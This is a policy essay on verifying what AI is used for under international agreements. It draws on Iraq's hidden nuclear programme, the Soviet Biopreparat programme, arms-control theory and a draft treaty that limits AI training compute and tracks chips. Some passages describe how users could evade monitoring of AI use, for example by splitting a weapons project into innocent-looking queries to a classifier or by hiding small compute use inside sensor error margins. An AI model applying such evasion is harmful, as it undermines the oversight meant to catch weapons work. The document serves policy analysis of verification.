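# Monitoring what AI is used for: why broad oversight can miss covert weapons development

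## What it means to monitor the use of AI

Monitoring AI means gathering information about who has AI systems, how big those systems are and what people do with them. Researchers and governments discuss it mostly in connection with international agreements, since a state is unlikely to limit its own AI work if it can't tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. Most proposals involve tracking things that are hard to hide, such as chips, electricity use and large training runs.

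An inspector can count a data centre's AI chips accurately without learning what they are used for. The inspector might know for certain that the site has 100,000 chips, and that they are running finished models rather than building new ones. Those models could be designing drugs or nerve agents, and the inspector might be unable to tell which, because the building, the power draw and the number of chips could be the same either way.

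The inspector does not know the *end use*, which is the purpose that an AI system's work finally serves, such as a vaccine, a delivery drone or a missile. Export-control law already relies on this idea. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes "catch-all" controls that can cover software that is on no control list if it is intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Purpose has to be considered because AI is *dual-use*, meaning usable for both civilian and military ends.

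*Compute* is the processing that AI chips do, or the stock of chips that can do it. *Training* uses compute to create or improve a model, and *inference* is running a finished model to do work. Limits on training compute, which are central to many treaty proposals, apply when somebody makes a new model. They don't cover a chemist who uses an existing model to work on a weapon, because that is inference.

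*Verification* is checking that another party keeps an agreed rule, usually with some access that party has granted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it in much this way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include satellite images and spying when a state uses them to check on an agreement, which it calls unilateral verification. Intelligence gathering in general needs neither a rule nor anybody's permission, so a spy agency can look for a weapons programme that no treaty forbids. But Harack and colleagues judge that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations without the other's cooperation.

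Verification normally starts from what the inspected party has declared. Confirming that a declared site does what its owner reports is fairly manageable, but showing that there is no undeclared activity anywhere is much harder, because no single piece of evidence settles it. Tracking chips helps a little because the stock is finite. The more chips inspectors can match to permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. Harack and colleagues note that secret chip production would make this count unreliable.

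A rule can also be perfectly verifiable and still fail to address the danger. Baker and colleagues give the example of verifying that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train. They leave open whether that number has much to do with the risk of concern.

### Five levels of observation

Monitoring of the work in a data centre can be divided into five levels of detail. The lower levels are *coarse-grained monitoring*, which covers quantities and categories. The higher levels are *fine-grained monitoring*, which covers the content of the work, such as the tasks people give to an AI system, the designs it produces, or what a particular plant makes.

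**Level 1: the existence and location of chips.** Satellites can spot large data centres, and inspectors can visit them. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes the low-tech version, in which inspectors count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. These checks establish the most computing the owner could do at the site, but not what the computing is used for. Baker and colleagues stress that finding a data centre is far from knowing what goes on in it.

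**Level 2 monitoring identifies the type of workload.** Training and inference tend to load chips and networks differently, so an observer might be able to tell them apart from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists classifying workloads from high-level chip measures as one way to let a data centre continue permitted work while ruling out large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes fairly simple instruments, such as power meters and bandwidth monitors, that engineers could fit to existing hardware, but notes that these can't attest to anything about the computation itself. Harack and colleagues report that it is very difficult to classify workloads reliably from data on hardware use, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. An inspector who correctly identifies a workload as inference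 is still in the position described at the start.

**Level 3: which model ran, and for whom.** Finding this out requires records from inside the system. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and chips that would log traces of their own activity, so that a checker could compare what ran with what the owner declared. Such records could reveal an unreported model, or one whose owner had trained away its safeguards. They are much less useful for determining purpose, because the same general model can serve both a hospital and an arms maker, and a customer list helps only if the names on it are informative. For an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run, there may be no company able to keep such a list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that one might also verify whether an AI system was in use in a particular industry,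 such as healthcare or the military. That would add useful detail, but a nerve-agent project inside a pharmaceutical firm would still appear as healthcare.

**Level 4: the content of the tasks.** The observer reads the requests and answers, or has a *classifier*, a program that flags text in a forbidden category, read them. This is the first level at which the observer can reliably tell the drug from the nerve agent, at least when the user asks openly. A careful user will hide the purpose, for example by splitting a project into questions that each look innocent, or by asking about aerodynamics without saying what the design is for. The content also doesn't show whether anyone acted on the answer. Because this level exposes many legitimate secrets, the trade-off between transparency and security is especially difficult here.

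**Level 5 is what somebody physically built afterwards.** The evidence is now outside the data centre, in factories, laboratories, purchases and test ranges. A missile on a test stand leaves little doubt about its end use, but many other things are ambiguous. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Observation at this level also comes late, and a finished weapon doesn't show which AI system, if any, helped to design it.

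The lower levels are weaker still when a project uses little compute. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. A weapons group that used one chip in a thousand at the data centre above would occupy 100 chips. Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could hide within the margin of error of sensors that measure things like power.

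The leading designs stay near the coarse end partly by choice. Harack and colleagues prefer to control how models are created rather than how people use them, because they think agreements about the sources of power, such as coal and steel, hold up better than agreements about tanks. Baker and colleagues say that leaving small-scale computing alone could be a merit, because it limits government overreach. They also concede that it isn't clear a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous, which is one of the most important points about the design when the concern is covert weapons work.

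### Why some technologies escape arms control

Whether states would accept closer monitoring depends on the technology as well as on politics. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have managed to limit quite a lot of it. They argue that whether states can limit a technology depends on two of its properties.

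*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical characteristics, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, patterns of deployment, and how quickly an owner could convert one form into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more to detect a violation.

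*Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. A technology with many uses and a low cost per unit is highly integrated. Integration determines how much an inspection harms the inspected party. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. Inspectors would want to visit civilian drone factories to check that nobody was secretly building armed drones there. They could also learn how a rival makes its best commercial power systems and how many military drones of every kind it could produce in a war.

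Putting the two properties together gives four zones. The numbers in the table count historical episodes.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites. Agreements with few obstacles from the technology. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspection. |
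| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with monitoring from outside or restricted inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". A state there needs to inspect the other side very closely to catch cheating, but the other side can't risk allowing it. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in this corner is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

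Vaynman and Volpe's data set covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Because a few changed character over time, the data set has 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of these as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. These ratings are somewhat weaker evidence because the same two people scored the technologies and judged how well the episodes fit the theory. The dead zone also contains few technologies. They found no agreement on motor vehicles that states even considered, so the claim about failed cooperation rests on four technologies.

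The case histories are more persuasive than the tally, especially two from the Cold War. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements on missiles followed. Better spy satellites may partly explain the change, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasized the physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

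Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from civilian technology. American analysts in the 1960s had little trouble distinguishing scientific satellites from weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains no verification provisions. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would disclose too much about American forces and civilian space activity. Bad relations alone don't explain these failures, because the two governments signed SALT II, on missiles, in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stalling.

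Nuclear technology shows that states may accept inspections even when a technology's peaceful and military uses are very hard to distinguish. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. An American official wrote in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Vaynman and Volpe attribute states' acceptance of inspections to the isolation of nuclear sites, since a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials did worry in 1967 that inspectors would carry out industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to the nuclear industry.

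One comparison fits the theory less well and suggests that its two scores don't determine outcomes by themselves. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same, rating both as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use and widespread in civilian industry. But they place only biotechnology in the dead zone, and the outcomes differ accordingly, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. Chemical companies pressed for limits on those inspections to protect trade secrets, and got a regime they could accept.

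### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their end use hidden in the code, and because AI is spreading into nearly every part of the armed forces and the economy. Their expectation of high integration seems right, and the problem is worse than it was for chemicals, which had a narrow range of military uses.

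Their evidence bears only indirectly on AI, however, because the data set excludes both means of production and technologies that only enable other weapons. An AI model that helps engineers design a missile is arguably both. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no agreements limit them. But they don't count this as support for the theory, because states had little to gain from limiting those technologies. States may have a good deal to gain from limiting AI.

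Low distinguishability is the more disputable half of the placement. Daley writes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain, so it is easier to see than the contents of a fermenter. But the same cluster may serve both commercial products and military programmes. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, had asked the same question about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and concluded that distinguishability is low on the whole but varies between a model's inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment. Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies what the observer is trying to see. Large clusters are fairly easy to see, but the end use of what runs on them is about as hard to see as anything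 in the data set.

The theory also holds monitoring technology constant, but the technology might change. Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort, using methods that check a computation without revealing it. If such methods worked, high integration would be much less of a problem. For AI inside weapons, they expect only limited verifiability even after the same effort.

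Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed changing the technology itself. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. This could help with systems that a state admits are military, but it would help less with covert programmes, because a state running one would have good reason to use an ordinary civilian model on ordinary chips. Their earlier article offers another fallback, which is to police what states do with a technology rather than what they develop or possess. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

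## Iraq and the Soviet Union: two weapons programmes that oversight missed

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites it declared. On 27 November 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agency announced that its inspectors had visited again and could account for all the nuclear material under safeguards, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament. By July 1991, inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium.

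The November finding was more or less correct. A British minister told parliament that the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion of safeguarded material in Iraq, and also that Iraq had got around the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Both can be true because the inspectors were checking only the safeguarded material.

### Material accounting

Nuclear safeguards work much like a stock check. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, and where. For each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. A plant that began the year with 100 kg, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 102 kg, the state has to explain the missing 8 kg. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

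The agency also has to decide how large a loss it must detect. It uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures determine how often inspectors visit, since nobody should be able to divert a significant quantity between two inspections.

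A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of plutonium. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate that a state of medium technical ability needs about 3.5 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg as its significant quantity, it would need about twice as many plutonium inspections, which it could hardly afford.

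But a smaller unit wouldn't have exposed Iraq's enrichment plants, because the stock check covers only the plants that a state declares. Secretly using uranium that never entered the declared stock doesn't create a discrepancy in the records either. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), when Iraq declared its nuclear material in April 1991, it still left out large amounts of uranium that it had secretly bought or made, enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, and the weapons centre at Al Atheer.

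Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors were already visiting. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community's assumption that states joining the NPT would keep their word. The agency's job was therefore to confirm declarations. Hans Blix, its director general at the time, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. Nuclear Inspection*) that his inspectors had failed to find the truth only because they lacked information.

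Iraq also cheated on a small scale inside declared facilities. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraqi scientists secretly made several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiated it in a research reactor and chemically separated plutonium from it. Inspections were designed to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, which is ten tonnes for natural uranium, so they could easily miss work this small.

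### How inspectors found the programme

Inspectors were able to uncover Iraq's enrichment programme only because Iraq had lost a war. The UN Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave them access to sites that Iraq had never declared. Iraq first said that it had nothing relevant to report. In late June, Iraqi officials refused inspectors entry at Abu Ghraib and Falluja and moved equipment away, but photographs of the equipment strengthened the suspicion that it was for enrichment. By early July, the inspectors had concluded that Iraq was using electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. On 7 July, Iraq admitted that it had a substantial enrichment programme.

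The programme was serious but unfinished. Iraq expected it to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. According to an IAEA assessment published by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had made major progress on weapon design but still faced significant obstacles.

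Even inspectors with these rights needed years to finish. Iraq denied until the summer of 1995 that Al Atheer was a weapons centre. It handed over many of its documents only after General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, left the country that August. Baute says that by the late 1990s the agency had a coherent picture, built from documents, staff interviews, purchase records, samples and tips from other governments.

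Poor access, which had hidden a real weapons programme in the 1980s, helped people believe in an imaginary one in 2002. After the inspectors left in December 1998, analysts outside Iraq had satellite images, defectors' stories and records of attempted purchases, and Baute complains that they took worst-case readings of this evidence at face value. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Baute notes that nothing discovered after the invasion contradicted the inspectors.

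### The Additional Protocol

The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can sign in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. It expands what the state must report and where inspectors may go. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that states must also declare some non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to nuclear plants. The protocol also makes it politically much easier to inspect a suspect site. Had it applied to Iraq, weapons work would have been harder to hide in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

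Inspectors also began to rely on environmental samples. They wipe a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory examines the particles it picks up. Enrichment scatters tiny amounts of uranium, and the share of uranium-235 in a particle indicates how far it was enriched. A plant declared to make reactor fuel shouldn't have particles of near-weapons-grade uranium on its walls. Inspectors can therefore learn about purpose as well as quantity, which is unusual, but only because the material leaves physical traces. Baker observes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

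The record since then is good. Baker reviewed the main nuclear agreements and found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures as of 2023. Inspectors or other monitors detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations under these systems. The older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. These findings rest on known cases, so a state that had cheated successfully would appear compliant.

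Baker is fairly optimistic that states could manage similar checks on large AI training runs if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also recommends setting up a limited system early, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. But in Iraq the weak system produced reassuring reports for years before anyone fixed it, which suggests a risk in this approach.

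Coverage is still incomplete. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency's most useful conclusion about a state is that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that in its review of 2025, the agency reached this conclusion for only 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

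Oversight also depends on the state continuing to let inspectors in. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but applied it only voluntarily, according to the IAEA (2025). On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

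Inspectors have also lost track of material they had once measured. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not explained what became of its highly enriched uranium. The stock stood at 440.9 kg, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. If all of it was enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran had reached, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

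### Biopreparat: a weapons programme inside real civilian work

Outsiders missed Iraq's enrichment plants because they weren't looking in the right buildings, but in the Soviet Union many of the buildings were in plain view. Biopreparat, a state organisation that made drugs and vaccines, was also the civilian arm of a biological weapons programme. The Soviet government set it up in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production sites, including a dozen major complexes. About half the staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes.

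A satellite photograph of a Biopreparat plant would have accurately shown a pharmaceutical plant. Better photographs wouldn't have helped much, because the civilian work was real and used the same organisms, skills and equipment as the weapons work. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives an earlier example from the military side. Scientists at a military institute in Kirov developed an anthrax vaccine for animals. Soviet vets gave it to more than 2 million animals during the Second World War and to 140 million in 1960. Anthrax deaths among domestic animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. In the 1950s the same institute led Soviet research on biological weapons, and anthrax was one of the diseases the programme weaponised. An outsider who learned that the institute was growing anthrax could plausibly have attributed it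 to either vaccine or weapons work.

Even a fatal accident didn't settle whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. Western officials suspected a laboratory leak. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock in the country did catch anthrax. The authorities closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

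The programme also kept secrets from its own staff. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions. Some learned what they knew from military scientists, while working with them or in relaxed moments. It's uncertain how many employees didn't know what their work was for, and FAS's even division of the staff doesn't settle this, since a vaccine researcher might have known about the weapons and a technician on the weapons side might not. But the division suggests a problem for any inspector relying on interviews, because a large share of the staff could have described their own jobs honestly without mentioning weapons.

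Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Little was known about him in the West, so officials treated his account with caution, according to his Guardian obituary (2001). It was still enough for the British prime minister, John Major, to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow in 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a more senior defector, confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992. In *Biohazard*, published under the name Ken Alibek, he says that Biopreparat's primary function was to develop and produce weapons, and that the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences took part. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

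Visits gave outsiders a limited view of the Soviet programme. British and American officials went to four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994 under a September 1992 agreement with Russia, according to an answer in Hansard, while Alibek counted more than forty sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the Ministry of Defence's part of the programme as larger and more important than Biopreparat, and still unknown to outsiders. Zilinskas notes that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed, and that senior officials under Vladimir Putin again claim the Soviet work was purely defensive. Outsiders have been unable to check insiders' accounts of most of the Soviet programme against documents and buildings, as inspectors eventually could in Iraq.

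### Two conventions

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, other states had no inspectors to send to Biopreparat. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) describes the convention's ban on developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring biological weapons. Its members rely mainly on national laws, export controls and self-reporting. States nearly agreed on a legally binding addition in 2001 but didn't finish it.

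Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit them, including ordinary commercial plants. The convention counts a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both some inks and mustard gas, so a tonne of it would be unremarkable at an ink factory but would need explaining at a site that makes no ink. Inspectors can check whether the quantity fits the stated use, even though they can't observe intent.

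The biological convention has a purpose test too. It permits agents in types and quantities that protective or other peaceful work can justify, and vaccine research plainly qualifies. Other states needed the right to visit Soviet plants and ask for that justification, because a better definition wouldn't have stopped the Soviet Union.

Inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably have made Biopreparat's work riskier, but it's hard to say how much they would have found. Quantities are less informative in biology, because a small culture can grow into a large one within days and a plant doesn't need to keep a stockpile. Inspectors would have had to judge whether vaccine work explained things like drying equipment, test chambers and staff records. Routine chemical inspections also go to declared plants, as the IAEA's did in Iraq. A member state can demand an inspection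 anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Dando and Whitby (2025) think a stronger Biological Weapons Convention would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though they don't expect such a change soon. Some officials and analysts hope AI could help instead. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, call these ideas largely untested and sometimes politically contentious. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI systems could search purchases of DNA-synthesis equipment and growth media for suspicious patterns, but also that a weapons programme could use AI to produce innocent-looking papers and purchases as cover. Both suggestions are plausible, but Annett and colleagues test neither.

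### Could AI make a hidden nuclear programme harder to find?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, try to put numbers on the contest between hiding and detection. They give each side a score on a common scale. Technology that helps a state build a bomb secretly starts at 20, and technology that helps others find the programme starts at 50. The model then works as follows:

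- The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve, 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. It rises quickly at first and levels off at 120. Allison and Herzog try three growth rates, which they associate with doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months.
- The detection score rises in jumps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments tend to improve detection after crises.
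- The gap between the scores determines the chance that others detect a secret programme. That chance is about even when the scores are level, and it never falls below 10%.
- States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year. This corresponds to ten technically capable states, each with a 0.5% chance of trying in any given year.

The expected number of undetected programmes, R, is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of missing one, added up over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected programme is then 1 − e^(−R).

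Allison and Herzog then vary detection and opportunism. In the "better detection" runs, governments make three larger upgrades, of 12, 10 and 10 points, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the "opportunism" runs, states become up to four times as likely to attempt a covert programme once hiding is well ahead of detection. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

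| Growth of hiding technology | Baseline | Better detection | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (36 months) | 16% | about 0% | 16% | about 0% |
| Medium (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the model, detection is nearly certain while the detection score is well ahead of the hiding score. The chance of detection drops close to the 10% floor soon after the crossover, the point when hiding overtakes detection. Without opportunism, R therefore comes to roughly 0.045 for every year after the crossover. The baseline crossover comes after about 6.3 years with slow growth, 4.4 with medium growth and 1.1 with fast growth. Better detection hardly helps in the fast case because it delays the crossover by only about four months.

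The model's result therefore depends almost entirely on whether hiding overtakes detection, and the model assumes conditions under which it does. The hiding score has a ceiling of 120, more than double the 59 points that detection reaches in the baseline. Allison and Herzog test ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above what hiding needs to overtake detection. If physical limits held the hiding score to 45, it would never catch up, and the risk would stay small however fast AI improved.

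The growth rates are also based on AI capabilities. The fastest follows a trend in those capabilities, and there is little evidence that the ability to hide an enrichment plant improves at the same speed. In the slow scenario, AI levels off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. AI systems have since passed that standard, so the scenario is outdated as a forecast of AI, but this is only weak evidence about concealment. Allison and Herzog point out that the final work on a weapon can happen in small laboratories and is already difficult to observe, which is why monitoring has concentrated on the production of uranium and plutonium. AI help with warhead design would matter for proliferation, but it would do little to change what can be detected. To make programmes much harder to find, AI would have to shrink or disguise the production plants. Allison and Herzog suggest that 3D-printed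 centrifuge parts and better plant designs might do this, but they don't show how much smaller a plant could become.

The Iraqi case makes it obvious that finding a plant nobody has reported is a different task from catching a diversion from a known store. Yet Allison and Herzog justify their detection curve with an IAEA goal of about a 90% chance of catching a significant diversion of material, which they take to imply that monitors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. The curve also doesn't match the 90% figure. With the starting scores of 20 and 50, it gives a detection chance above 99.99%, which is hard to believe even with today's stronger safeguards.

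The sensitivity tests are also inconsistent. In one passage, Allison and Herzog say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the number of undetected programmes in the fast scenarios. In the appendix, a much larger increase, from 5% to 25%, has only a modest effect. The equations support the appendix. Raising the minimum from 10% to 15% lowers the chance of missing a programme from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the number of undetected programmes by about 6%.

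Allison and Herzog say that the model isn't a predictive tool, and citing the 76% as a forecast would be a mistake. The model assumes that AI has made nuclear programmes harder to detect, so it can't be used as evidence for that. It does give reasonable support to the claim that if hiding improves much faster than detection, upgrades made after a crisis will come too late, and governments would do better to limit access to the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

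## A treaty that counts chips and training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for limiting AI by treaty, with fifteen draft articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it would plausibly lead to human extinction. Their draft wasn't designed to catch weapons programmes, but it is a useful test case because it would put inspectors at nearly every large collection of AI chips in the world, and a weapons programme could still comply with it.

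The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. Both countries would also keep checking on each other with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned. States that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips from members.

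### The limits on training

The draft measures training in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The rules depend on how many steps a training run takes:

- Above 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion), training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over all the training code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
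- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without telling the coalition.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts lower, at 10^23.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban's threshold would be below the frontier of that time. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the threshold in mid-2025, and the owners of those models could keep using them.

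Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into training it. They chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while floating-point operations (FLOP) are fairly easy to define and measure. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute. They compare it with the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

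The right compute threshold is hard to choose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four treaty proposals that specify a ban, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. A ban starting at 10^27 would have stopped none of these models, although the two proposals with that limit would also require a license for training from 10^25 upwards.

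Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone. This is the main reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

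### From the factory to a monitored site

The treaty counts chips in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

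A new AI chip made after the agreement takes effect contains memory from one of three companies. TSMC in Taiwan very probably makes its processor, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors follow the chip from this stage through packaging, testing and assembly into a server. If they can't monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips. The technical body must receive 14 days' notice before the chip is moved and can send someone to watch. At the declared site, the chip's type, location and serial number go into a register that the state updates at least every 90 days. A broken chip still counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

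Koopmanschap and Barten looked for where such a system would fail first. They are not very worried about new chips, because so few companies can make them that the coalition could halt production if tracking failed, and a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today. Thieves could still steal chips in transit, and this would matter more as dangerous work came to need fewer chips.

They also think inspectors could control the declared sites, using cameras, power and network measurements, and methods for checking what the chips computed. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would largely confine a site to running finished models. As a last resort, the site's power could be cut. But inspectors would have little time to react. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 chips could carry out an illegal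 training run from scratch in under three hours. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each state carries out the controls properly, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's compliance.

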